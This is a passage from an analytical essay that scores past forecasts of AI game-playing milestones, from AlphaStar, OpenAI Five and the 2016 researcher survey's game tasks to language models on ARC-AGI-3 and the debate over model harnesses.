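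An even stricter standard requires a program to play from the images on the screen. The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers included this requirement, so AlphaStar did not settle the survey's StarCraft question. Early in 2019, Korzekwa asked 20 acquaintances how long it would take to build a program that saw only the screen, acted at human speed and was clearly better than the best players. Their median answer was two years. Unless a program has done this without attracting much notice, that estimate was too short by more than five years.

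The next table scores the forecasts under two standards. It treats the original StarCraft and StarCraft II as one game, which favors AlphaStar because it played only StarCraft II. Song's four opponents played the original.

| Forecast | If the win over MaNa counts | If only a formal match win over a champion at human speed counts |
|---|---|---|
| Lim, March 2016: AI cannot beat people | Wrong in under 3 years | Right so far |
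| Byun, spring 2017: not in his lifetime | Wrong in under 2 years | Right so far |
| Churchill, spring 2017: 5 to 10 years | About 3 to 8 years too late; wait ratio about 3 to 6 | Not yet settled; the range runs to 2027 |
| Churchill, later in 2017: 5 years | Nearly 4 years too late; wait ratio about 4 | At least 4 years too soon; at most 0.54 |
| Song, October 2017: under 3 to 4 years, with enough investment | Right | At least 5 years too soon; at most 0.44 |
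| Korzekwa's respondents, early 2019: 2 years, from the screen alone | Does not apply | At least 5 years too soon; at most 0.26 |

Churchill's second forecast was therefore either much too pessimistic or much too optimistic. The wording suggests it was too pessimistic, because WIRED reported it as a guess about when a program "can beat a human". His earlier forecast is harder to judge, because the question was about a professional "like Byun or Lee", and both had held a higher standing in the game than MaNa.

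Byun's forecast is easier to judge because he was talking about professionals in general and had rejected any limit on the program's speed. By those terms he was wrong within two years, and complaints about AlphaStar's fast clicking don't excuse the error. Lee Jaedong, who wanted a speed cap, could reasonably have refused to count the same games.

### OpenAI Five and a smaller game of Dota

The Dota 2 program OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, but at a reduced version of the game. In June 2018, OpenAI said it aimed to beat a team of top professionals that August at The International, the game's world championship, using a limited set of characters. The program lost both its matches there, even though it was playing a cut-back version, as Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* notes. In April 2019 it beat OG, the 2018 champions, two games to none.

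OpenAI had stated an aim, not a forecast. If it had been a forecast, it would have been about eight months too early, with a wait ratio of 0.2 because the predicted wait was only two months.

The OG match had substantial restrictions. The teams chose from 17 heroes, when the full game had more than 100, and some of the rules were simpler. Much of the skill in professional Dota lies in choosing five heroes that work well together and against the other team's five, and a small pool greatly reduces the number of combinations. Vinyals and colleagues add that OpenAI Five used hand-written code for some parts of the game and did not have to look through a camera. These differences are real, although Vinyals and colleagues had an interest in the comparison because their own program was a rival.

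After the match, OpenAI let the public play against the program online, and it won 99.4% of the games. This is a win rate against volunteers, so it isn't comparable to AlphaStar's 99.8%, which is a percentile rank among all active players on a server. A strong professional could win 99% of games against volunteers and still be far from the best in the world.

A 2017 prediction that a program would beat the Dota 2 champions by 2020 would have been right only for a restricted version of the game. No program is known to have beaten a champion team with all the heroes available, as they are in professional tournaments.

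Experts at a conference in Shanghai, apparently in 2019, predicted that AI would defeat the world's best competitive gamers within three years. Sixth Tone reported that top players could still beat the most sophisticated programs. If the OG match counts, AI may already have reached that milestone when the experts spoke. If it does not, and they meant formal matches at the full versions of games such as StarCraft II, their prediction was at least four years too early.

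### Musk's challenge to T1

On 25 November 2025 Elon Musk wrote "Let's see if Grok 5 can beat the best human team" at League of Legends in 2026. He said Grok 5, the next large model planned by his company xAI, was designed to play any game "just by reading the instructions and experimenting", according to PCGamesN's *Elon Musk wants Grok AI to challenge League of Legends*. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five had each trained on a single game.

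Musk set stricter conditions than AlphaStar or OpenAI Five had faced. Grok would have to watch the monitor through a camera, with eyesight no better than a normal person's, and could not react or click faster than a human. Ngo (2025), in *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok*, adds that it would have no direct access to the game's code or data. A win on these terms would avoid most of the objections to AlphaStar's first ten games.

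T1, the South Korean team that had won the last three world championships, replied "We are ready". Marc Merrill, a co-founder of the game's publisher, Riot Games, offered to discuss it. Yiliang Peng (Doublelift), a retired American star, promised to shave his head if he lost to Grok and said there was "no way this would happen". Marcin Jankowski, a well-known European player, backed T1's leading player, Lee Sang-hyeok (Faker). According to Sheep Esports (2025), most commentators considered T1 heavy favourites.

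None of these statements gives a probability that could be scored. Musk's "Let's see if" is not a prediction, and neither side is known to have bet money. The reported terms also omit details that could decide the result, such as how many games the teams would play and whether one copy of Grok would control all five characters. Even if they played at human speed, five copies that shared everything they saw would have an advantage over five people who have to talk to each other.

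By early December 2026 there was no sign of a match or of Grok 5. Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5 in July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and Grok 4.6 in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). A blog post from about that time by the software vendor CometAPI said Grok 5 was in training and due before the end of the year, after another update, Grok 4.7. If the year ends without a match, Musk will have missed his date and the players' confidence will remain untested.

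## The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers and its eight game questions

In May and June 2016, soon after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, AI Impacts and its collaborators put questions about games to a broad sample of machine-learning researchers. Most other people who predicted game results had been asked by a journalist or had a stake in the answer. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that the team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the field's two leading conferences in 2015. The invitation did not reveal the survey's subject. The 352 researchers who replied (21%) had spent less time in the field on average than non-respondents (8.6 years against 11.1) and had fewer citations, but they came from much the same regions.

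The survey included 32 narrow tasks, eight of them about games. Each respondent saw four of the 32, chosen at random, so between 24 and 44 people answered each game question. They estimated when the task would be "feasible", or within a year's reach of a leading lab. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the full wording and the median answers:

| Task, in brief | Years until 10%, 50% and 90% likely | Chance within 10 years |
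|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 1, 3, 5.5 | 70% |
| Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best humans | 2, 4, 6 | 90% |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time, given a video of the screen | 2, 5, 10 | 70% |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play | 2, 5, 10 | 40% |
| Beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played | 3.5, 8.5, 19.5 | 10% |
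| Outperform professional game testers on all Atari games | 5, 10, 15 | 50% |
| Play a randomly chosen computer game as well as a novice after less than 10 minutes of play | 5, 10, 15 | 25% |
| Explain a machine's moves, in any game it plays well, so that a layman finds the explanation concise and complete | 5, 10, 15 | 30% |

The medians don't show how widely the respondents disagreed. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the 2016 answers in *Forecasting AI Progress* and found ten-year probabilities ranging from 5% to 100% for StarCraft and from 0% to 100% for poker. They give a median of 55% for StarCraft, based on only 12 answers, whereas AI Impacts gives 70%.

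### Two ways of asking

The two columns of answers come from different people. Half of the respondents got *fixed-probabilities* questions and estimated how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half got *fixed-years* questions and estimated the chance that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

Both questions should produce the same forecast. A person's beliefs about when machines will be able to do a task can be drawn as a curve of probability rising over time, and the two questions ask for different points on that curve. If researchers asked for the year when the chance reaches 50% typically answer ten years from now, those asked for the chance within ten years should typically answer about 50%.

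Among the game tasks, this holds only for the one about all Atari games, and even there the answers diverge later. Researchers who got the fixed-probabilities question thought the task would be 90% likely after 15 years, while those who got the fixed-years question gave it only a 60% chance within 20. The gaps are much larger for some other tasks. The first group thought beating novices at half of Atari games would be 90% likely after ten years, but the second put the chance at 40%. For Go, the first group gave a 50% chance after eight and a half years, while the second gave 10% within ten years and 25% within 20.

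With so few answers per question, some of these gaps could be due to chance. Levermore checked ten of the 32 tasks at the ten-year mark and found that the fixed-years answers were later for five, the same for three and earlier for two. But the same tendency appeared in pilot tests and in every later round of the survey. In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues found that respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task within 17 years when the question fixed the probabilities, and within 34 years when it fixed the years. One possible reason is that asking when something will happen, unlike asking how likely it is, implies that it will happen.

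Another change of wording made an even larger difference in 2016. The combined forecast for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 45 years, but for machines that could do every occupation it was 122 years. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 essay on the surveys, Alexander suggests that many respondents had no settled view and made up an answer, so small changes in the question could change their answers a lot. That seems likely for human-level AI. It is less obvious for games, where researchers knew the current programs, but the Atari and Go answers suggest that something similar happened.

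### Angry Birds

In Angry Birds, the player launches birds from a catapult at towers of blocks and tries to destroy the towers efficiently. Programs compete at the game in a contest held at a major AI conference. Of all 32 tasks, the researchers expected machines to achieve this one soonest. The lowest probability that any of 24 respondents gave for success within ten years was 30%, and at least half of them gave 90% or more.

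No program had done it by January 2022, according to Zhang and colleagues, or by June 2023, according to Alexander. June 2023 was a year after the date by which the median researcher had been 90% sure of success. Alexander counts this as the only one of the 32 forecasts to miss by that much.

Angry Birds is hard for programs partly because they must play *new* levels. A program can learn by repetition where to hit a familiar tower, but it must predict how the blocks of an unfamiliar one will fall. A small difference in where a bird lands can decide whether the tower collapses, and each shot changes the structure that the next bird must hit. Game-tree search works in chess because the program can compute exactly what position each move leads to. An Angry Birds program receives only video, so it has to estimate the result of every shot. The contest's organisers speculated in 2021 that deep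 learning was poorly suited to the task for this reason.

Another explanation, from Zhang and colleagues, is that no large organisation had tried to beat humans at Angry Birds. Academic teams with modest computing resources had won the contest in most years. The Angry Birds forecasters may have wrongly assumed that a large lab would try, whereas many Go forecasters had overlooked what such a lab could do.

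That matters because the researchers were predicting what a leading lab could do. A contest among university teams can't show that DeepMind would have failed, so the task may have been feasible for years without anyone demonstrating it. The published verdicts are also more than three years old. The scoring below counts the task as unmet, then shows how the results change if it was feasible.

### Atari and Brundage's forecasts

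Researchers test learning programs on old Atari console games because one method can try to learn dozens of different games from scratch. In 2015 DeepMind's *deep Q-network* outperformed professional game testers on 47% of the games it played. To compare games with very different points systems, researchers convert each score to a scale on which random play is 0% and a tester's score is 100%:

100 × (program − random) / (tester − random).

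Suppose random play earns 200 points, a tester 1,200 and a program 3,200. The program then scores 300%.

Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, used this scale to make some unusually precise forecasts early in 2017. He scored them himself a year later, with advice from the Atari researcher Marc Bellemare, in what Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, calls a mixed result. Eight of the settled forecasts were about games or similar test environments:

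| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Probability | Brundage's verdict | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best median Atari score of 300–500% | 80% | True | 0.04 |
| Best median Atari score of 400–500% | 60% | True | 0.16 |
| Best mean Atari score of 1,500–4,000% | 60% | True | 0.16 |
| Over 120% on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | False | 0.49 |
| Mean and median over 120% in DeepMind's Labyrinth environments | 60% | True | 0.16 |
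| A program matches an earlier one's Atari score with 5% of its data | 70% | True | 0.09 |
| One of the top three programs in the yearly StarCraft contest uses deep learning | 60% | False | 0.36 |
| No human beats AlphaGo in a five-game match | 90% | True | 0.01 |

These average 0.18, better than the 0.22 that Brundage reports for all his 2017 forecasts. He made the first three by extending a graph of past scores, much as chess forecasters had done with ratings. He thought he did worst when he relied on a few optimistic experts or on how much excitement a topic had attracted.

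However, Brundage had not specified how much computing power a program could use. Ape-X, the system that reached a median of 434%, used far more than earlier ones. The best median with resources comparable to those of 2016 was 223%. Bellemare thought the first three forecasts would all be false if programs were held to comparable resources, and counting them as false raises the score for the eight to 0.31. Performance can reach a predicted level on time because someone spent more money, which is fine if the forecast is about results but misleading if it is about better methods.

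Brundage also gave a 50% chance that a program would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018, and he later turned this into a bet. AlphaStar beat its first professional less than three weeks before the deadline, but DeepMind didn't announce the win until January 2019.

A high median isn't enough to meet the survey's standard, because a program can score 400% on most games and still fail on some. Montezuma's Revenge was one of the hardest because a player must explore a great deal before earning points, so a program that learns from its score gets little guidance. No program reliably scored over 120% on it in 2017.

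### Agent57 and the disputed baseline

In March 2020 DeepMind published Agent57, which beat the human benchmark on the standard set of 57 Atari games. Zhang and colleagues count the survey's task as met, but Levermore and Alexander both listed it as unmet in 2023.

Agent57 met the milestone on the more reasonable reading of the survey question. The standard in the question was "professional game testers", and the benchmark uses such testers' scores. Testers are not necessarily expert players, so beating their scores does not make a program better than the best humans. That is a plausible objection to claims that Agent57 is superhuman, but not to counting the forecast as met. The question's wording was also "all Atari games", which 57 games do not literally satisfy because the console had several hundred. But respondents probably had the standard set in mind, because the question referred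 to the deep Q-network and to Frostbite, a game in that set.

It did so 3.8 years after the survey. The researchers who named a date had expected even odds after ten years, a wait ratio of 2.6. The result also depends on how one combines the answers. Both Grace's and Zhang's teams fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers. Grace and colleagues then averaged the curves' probabilities year by year and got a wait of 8.8 years, or early 2025. Zhang and colleagues took the median of the numbers that define the curves' shapes and got late 2033. Both dates were too late, the first by five years and the second by more than 13.

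The other Atari task tests how quickly a program learns. Its target is much lower, since the program needs to beat only novices, at only half of the games. But it gets only 20 minutes of play, while the deep Q-network used hundreds of hours. Brundage's successful forecast about using 5% of the data is evidence of progress toward faster learning. Even so, a 20-fold saving would cut 200 hours of play to ten, which is still 30 times the limit. Neither 2023 review counted the task as met.

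### Resolving the other tasks

Poker is the clearest forecasting success. All three published reviews count Pluribus, a six-player poker program from July 2019, as meeting the milestone. It never entered the World Series of Poker, but the survey asked only for play good enough to win. The median researcher had given even odds of reaching the milestone within three years, and Pluribus took about three years and one month.

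Whether machines have met the task of explaining their moves is more doubtful. Levermore and Alexander both counted it as met. Alexander says ChatGPT satisfied five tasks when it came out in November 2022, and explaining moves was evidently one of them, because the forecasts he lists for the five include a nine-year wait that matches this task. Under the survey's wording, an explanation can feel complete to a layman without being the program's actual reason for a move, but it has to work for any game that a machine plays well. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the question in 2019, they asked instead for explanations that help a novice improve, which is easier to test.

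AlphaStar did not meet the StarCraft milestone, because the milestone required playing from video of the screen and AlphaStar did not use video. Zhang and colleagues also judged the milestone unmet, though they wrongly describe AlphaStar as using video. The survey set no limit on the program's speed, so the task is easier than the fair contest players wanted. A leading lab could plausibly have met the milestone by 2026.

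AlphaGo had already shown that a program could win at Go, so the Go question was about learning from fewer games. The survey estimated that AlphaGo had played 100 million games against itself and that Lee Sedol had played 50,000 in his life, so a program would have to learn from about 1/2,000 as many games as AlphaGo. In 2023, Levermore and Alexander judged that neither this task nor the task of playing an unfamiliar game after ten minutes had been achieved. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, tests an ability related to the second task, but it uses small puzzles instead of randomly chosen existing computer games.

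### Scoring the ten-year forecasts

The ten years ended in May and June 2026. In the next table, a task counts as met if someone had publicly done it by then. Where there is no clear later result, the table keeps the 2023 verdict.

| Task | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | 0.70 | Met (1) | 0.0900 |
| All Atari games | 0.50 | Met (1) | 0.2500 |
| Explaining moves | 0.30 | Met (1) | 0.4900 |
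| StarCraft from video | 0.70 | Not met (0) | 0.4900 |
| Angry Birds | 0.90 | Not met (0) | 0.8100 |
| Half of Atari in 20 minutes | 0.40 | Not met (0) | 0.1600 |
| Unfamiliar game | 0.25 | Not met (0) | 0.0625 |
| Go from few games | 0.10 | Not met (0) | 0.0100 |
| **Total** | **3.85** | **3** | **2.3625** |

The squared errors on the eight questions add up to 2.3625, which gives a Brier score of 0.295, worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Angry Birds alone accounts for a third of that sum. The researchers were roughly right about how many tasks would be met, since their probabilities add up to 3.85 and the actual number was three, but they were less good at predicting which ones.

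The score depends heavily on the verdicts:

| Change to the verdicts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.295 |
| All Atari games not met | 0.295 |
| Explaining moves not met | 0.245 |
| StarCraft met | 0.245 |
| Angry Birds met | 0.195 |
| StarCraft and Angry Birds both met | 0.145 |
| Half of Atari in 20 minutes met | 0.320 |
| Unfamiliar game met | 0.358 |
| Go from few games met | 0.395 |
| All eight tasks met | 0.333 |

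The dispute over Agent57 doesn't affect the score, because a forecast of 50% earns the same score either way. Using the 55% median for StarCraft instead of 70% would lower the main score to 0.272. The largest uncertainty is what counts as "feasible". If a leading lab could have mastered StarCraft and Angry Birds within a year of June 2026, the researchers predicted well, even if no lab did so. A public demonstration as late as June 2027 could still show that a task was feasible in time.

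The same verdicts provide a small test of the two ways of asking. Grace and colleagues knew of no clear guidance on which was more accurate, so they gave both equal weight. To score the fixed-probabilities answers at ten years, one can use the highest probability that the median respondent had reached by then. That is 90% for poker, Angry Birds, StarCraft and the 20-minute Atari task, and 50% for the other four. Judged by what people have publicly done, these forecasts score 0.43, much worse than the 0.295 for the more cautious fixed-years answers. But if all eight tasks were in fact feasible, the fixed-probabilities answers would do better, scoring 0.13 against 0.333.

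### Two reviews from 2023

Levermore scored all 32 tasks in early 2023, long before the ten-year forecasts could be checked. He therefore used the fixed-probabilities answers and worked out what probability they implied for five and a half years after the survey, allowing one more year for a lab to carry out a feasible task. If the median researcher expected a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, Levermore treated the forecast as 10%, which makes the forecasts look more cautious than they were.

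Levermore's post gives a Brier score of 0.21 in one version and 0.19 in another. The verdicts in his table produce 0.21. Changing one verdict on a task with a 10% forecast would be enough to produce 0.19, but both versions count ten tasks as met.

Levermore also tested whether the forecasts would have scored better if they had all been later or earlier. In the version that scored 0.21, multiplying every predicted wait by 1.5 worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27, and dividing it by 1.5 worsened the score to 0.29. Shuffling the forecasts among the tasks gave 0.31. The researchers therefore had the general pace about right and some idea of which tasks would come first.

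He concluded that AI had progressed more slowly than expected in games and robotics and faster in writing text and code. His own figures only moderately support the conclusion about games. By his rounding rule, the forecasts implied 2.8 successes among the eight game tasks, and he counted two, poker and explaining moves. For the other 24 tasks they implied four successes, and he counted eight. If Agent57 counts as meeting the all-Atari task, the games total rises to three and the shortfall disappears, although games would still have progressed more slowly relative to the forecasts than the other tasks. The Brier score for the game tasks would then worsen from 0.20 to 0.30, because the researchers had given the all-Atari task only a 10% chance by that date.

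Zhang and colleagues' list of successes gives the opposite impression. They counted only two of the 2016 tasks they tracked as met by January 2022, compared with an expected 3.9. Both were games, poker and Atari. The two reviews were only a year apart, so their different judgments of individual tasks probably explain the contrast as much as anything that happened in between.

Alexander was impressed by the 2016 forecasts overall. He counted six errors in each direction and found almost all the dates nearly right. The errors on games were more one-sided. Researchers had given machines even odds of succeeding at StarCraft, Angry Birds and the 20-minute Atari task by 2021, but machines had still not achieved any of the three when he wrote.

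### The same questions in 2019, 2022 and 2023

In autumn 2019 Zhang and colleagues asked a new sample of researchers about some of the same tasks. They replaced "feasible" with "achieved and made public" to make the outcomes easier to check, and left out poker because Pluribus had already succeeded at it. AI Impacts repeated all 32 of its original questions in 2022. The table gives the median year in which respondents expected each task to become 50% likely, using the fixed-probabilities answers for 2016 and 2019 and Alexander's list for 2022.

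| Task | 2016 survey | 2019 survey | 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | 2019 | Not asked | 2027 |
| Angry Birds | 2020 | 2021 | 2024 |
| StarCraft from video | 2021 | Not asked | 2025 |
| Half of Atari in 20 minutes | 2021 | Not asked | 2027 |
| Go from few games | About 2025 | Not asked | 2032 |
| All Atari games | 2026 | 2023 | 2027 |
| Unfamiliar game | 2026 | Not asked | 2032 |
| Explaining moves | 2026 | 2026 | 2031 |

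The 2019 respondents expected success on Atari too late. Most of them answered five or six months before Agent57, yet the median respondent gave a 10% chance of success within a year, for a squared gap of 0.81. They gave Angry Birds a 50% chance in the same year.

In the 2022 survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would achieve the poker task by 2027, although Pluribus had done so in 2019. Respondents may have assumed that a question about a finished task meant something harder. Alexander checked this explanation against five tasks that were still undone during the survey and that ChatGPT met about three months after it closed. The median forecasts for those tasks were still four to ten years away. He also found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which respondents expected tasks to be achieved and the order in which they were.

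Alexander's explanation is that people expect a task that sounds moderately hard to take some standard time, such as five or ten years, whatever year it is. He compares this to Platt's law, which says that forecasts of human-level AI always seem to put it about 30 years away. Across all 32 tasks, the median date moved three years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, half the six years that had passed. For the eight game tasks, the median shift was five and a half years.

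The later dates are only partly a sign of bad forecasting. If a program has not mastered Angry Birds by the date a forecaster named, the forecaster has to name a later one. This mostly explains why the dates for StarCraft, Angry Birds and the 20-minute Atari task moved back. Poker is different, because the date moved back eight years after the milestone had been reached. The all-Atari task is also different if one accepts that Agent57 achieved it. Researchers in one part of machine learning may not have followed results in another. The survey sampled the whole field, and few respondents can have worked on poker.

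The 2023 round was much larger, with about 250 estimates for each task. Forecasts of human-level AI were 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, but the answers about games changed little. Grace and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 dates for six of the game tasks and found no statistically significant differences. The 2023 survey still included poker. It also added researchers from four more conferences and journals, whose answers closely matched those of the original group on nearly every task. The main exception was the all-Atari question, on which the two groups differed by four and a half years. Agent57 had appeared three years before the survey.

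## Language models in games they were not built for

Programmers built Deep Blue only to play chess, and DeepMind trained AlphaStar only on StarCraft II. Since about 2023, forecasters have increasingly asked whether a general language model can learn a game it was not built to play. One example is whether Grok 5 can learn League of Legends from the instructions, as Elon Musk plans. The 2016 survey included an early version of this question, about playing an unfamiliar computer game after ten minutes.

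Forecasts about language models have to specify more conditions than the older forecasts did. A forecast about a match against a chess champion mainly had to specify the opponent, the number of games and the time limit. A forecast about a language model also has to specify how much material about the game its training data may already include, whether its developers may train it further on the game, and how much help it may get from other software.

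### What a harness does

A language model receives text or images and produces text. It can't press a button, and it remembers nothing from earlier requests unless something sends it the information again. Developers call the software that does these jobs a *harness*. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, explains that the harness sets which tools a model can use, what it remembers between requests and how the software manages the text it receives. In a game, a typical harness repeats four steps:

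1. It sends the model the current state of the game, as a picture or a grid of numbers, with any notes from earlier turns.
2. The model reasons about the position and names an action.
3. The harness carries out that action in the game.
4. It keeps some record of the turn for the next request.

The fourth step matters a lot in long games because a few hundred moves with reasoning can exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once. The harness may drop the oldest turns, replace them with a summary, or let the model save notes in files. Some harnesses also supply maps, let the model run programs, or include advice that a person wrote for that game.

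Game-specific help can greatly change a model's score. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a puzzle game without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had developed on similar games. The higher score shows that the model could read the grid and choose sensible moves. The harness did not carry over to another game, where the model scored 0.0% with and without it.

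### Games without instructions

The foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 original games, in March 2026. It published 25 and kept the other 110 private for testing. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games are turn-based, so reaction speed, which caused much argument over AlphaStar, doesn't matter.

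The designers tried to make prior knowledge useless. They avoided letters, numbers, familiar pictures and any resemblance to existing games. To check that two games were different enough, they tested whether one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions. They aimed to reject levels that random key presses would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts. Each game starts with an easy level that introduces the basic mechanism, and later levels combine it with others.

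About 500 members of the public tried the games, with ten people playing each one. A game qualified if at least two of its ten players finished every level. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summarised the results as "Humans score 100%", meaning that people have completed every game, though a typical person would not complete all of them.

### Scoring by number of actions

Models earn points for finishing levels in few actions. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is

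(h / a)²,

with a ceiling slightly above 1. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% of the credit, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. In practice the testers stop a model once it has used five times the human median on a level. Thinking costs nothing, because only moves in the game count as actions.

Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. Suppose a model matches the baseline on the first level, needs twice as many actions on the second and third, and gets stuck on the fourth. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15, or 15%, even though it finished three of the five levels. The final score is the average over all games.

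The foundation changed the baseline in April, three weeks after the launch. The original baseline for each level was the second-best human result, and no level could earn more than 100%. Under these rules, a trader on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, scored only 76.6% on an eight-level game after falling short on a couple of levels, even though the trader finished in 469 actions against a total baseline of 577. ARC Prize conceded in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* that the old baseline rewarded luck. The new baseline is roughly the median among players who completed the level, and a model can make up for a poor level by beating the baseline on others. It is still fairly demanding because it leaves out everyone who gave up.

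### From below 1% to 100%

The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.10%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the next models also scored below 0.50%, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%.

ARC Prize examined 160 recorded games and reasoning records to find out why these two models failed. They usually identified what a key did but didn't work out how that helped them win. They also mistook the games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted moves testing rules that did not apply. Sometimes they finished a level despite misunderstanding the rules, which misled them later. In one game, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. That assumption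 failed on the second level, and Opus never recovered.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score by July was 7.78%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the score "scandalous" for a model so capable elsewhere.

In early September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model had scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's own way of preserving the model's reasoning. Other companies' models soon reached similar levels. The table uses ARC Prize's published scores, including those in its *Results*, and takes the standard-harness scores for the last three models from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

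| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.0% |

Extrapolating from the March to July scores would not have predicted the September result. Linear growth would have put the best score at about 12% in early September, and exponential growth would have put it at around 30%. The scoring partly explains the jump. Because the score depends on the square of efficiency, a model that cuts its actions from three times the baseline to the baseline goes from 11% to 100%. ARC Prize also found that models tend either to fail to learn how a game works or to learn it and then play about as efficiently as a person.

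The designers also wrote in September that, before the launch, they had "hypothesized that action efficiency would remain a dividing line between humans and AI". They expected that a model might eventually solve the games but would need to explore much more than a person. Instead, in a run in the provider's harness that scored 98.6%, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The designers' expectation failed just over five months after the launch, though they had given no date or probability that could be scored.

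Astra was much less cost-efficient. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 private games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize had paid its human players roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

### Whether the provider's harness counts

In April the ARC Prize Foundation said that its official leaderboard would not use harnesses, because it wanted to measure the models rather than the ingenuity of people who had studied the games. The official tests gave every model the same short prompt and carried its entire reply forward to the next turn, a minimal setup that the foundation later called the standard harness.

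Many current models reason privately before they write a reply. The standard harness discards that reasoning after every move and keeps only what the model wrote down. OpenAI objected to this in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). One setting kept the model's private reasoning between moves. The other turned on *compaction*, which condenses a long history so that the model can continue. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official tests.

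ARC Prize built the same two features into its provider adapter. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort, even when OpenAI's reasoning setting was "none". In the standard harness, it scored 62.7% at maximum effort and 17.5% at low effort. Constantin points out that access to its earlier work improved the model's score more than additional reasoning did. She also criticises a widely shared comparison, repeated in her own publication, between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because the two models had used different harnesses. The fair comparison was 62.7% against 7.8%.

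The adapter seems the fairer test for comparing a model with people, because the human baseline comes from people who remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. Someone who kept only a written note after each move would probably play worse too. The adapter also contains no advice about the games, so ARC Prize's main objection to harnesses doesn't apply to it. There is still a reasonable case for the standard harness. It treats all providers alike, and ARC Prize believes that a truly general system should be able to keep adequate notes for itself. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

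Scores from other harnesses are weaker evidence. Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. They report about 99%, but on the public games, which are easier and which harness designers can study. They also used a second model to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. Strands Agents, which makes harness software, reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%.

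The foundation's open competition gives better evidence of what a harness can add, because the programs play games that the entrants have not seen. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that ran a compressed open model on a single graphics card, with no internet connection, and scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. It tested guesses about the rules in short bursts of moves and saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files. Small models without such support did far worse. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% in ARC Prize's tests in November, although it had solved 81.7% of the earlier ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which involve no interaction.

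Training on similar material may have raised any of these scores. The foundation believes that leading models had trained on much material resembling its two earlier tests, whether or not their developers intended it. To prevent this, it made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones, but a company could still train a model on thousands of invented games of the same general type. Such a model would deserve less credit for adapting to something new.

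Tools also make it harder to compare models with human players. In another test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, and Astra wrote a small set of programs for each game, including search algorithms and planners. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict patrols. ARC Prize credits such results to the model and its tools together, because the human players had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

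In chess, the result would depend on which tools the language model may use. Ordinary chess engines are far stronger than any grandmaster, so a model that could consult one would win easily while contributing almost nothing. A model that wrote its own engine during the game would contribute more, since it would have to understand the rules and program a search, but the search would still choose the moves. Forecasters who predict that a language model will beat a grandmaster therefore need to specify whether the model may run code. If it may not, the model has to keep track of the position and calculate variations in its own reasoning, which is what people usually mean when they ask whether a language model can play chess.

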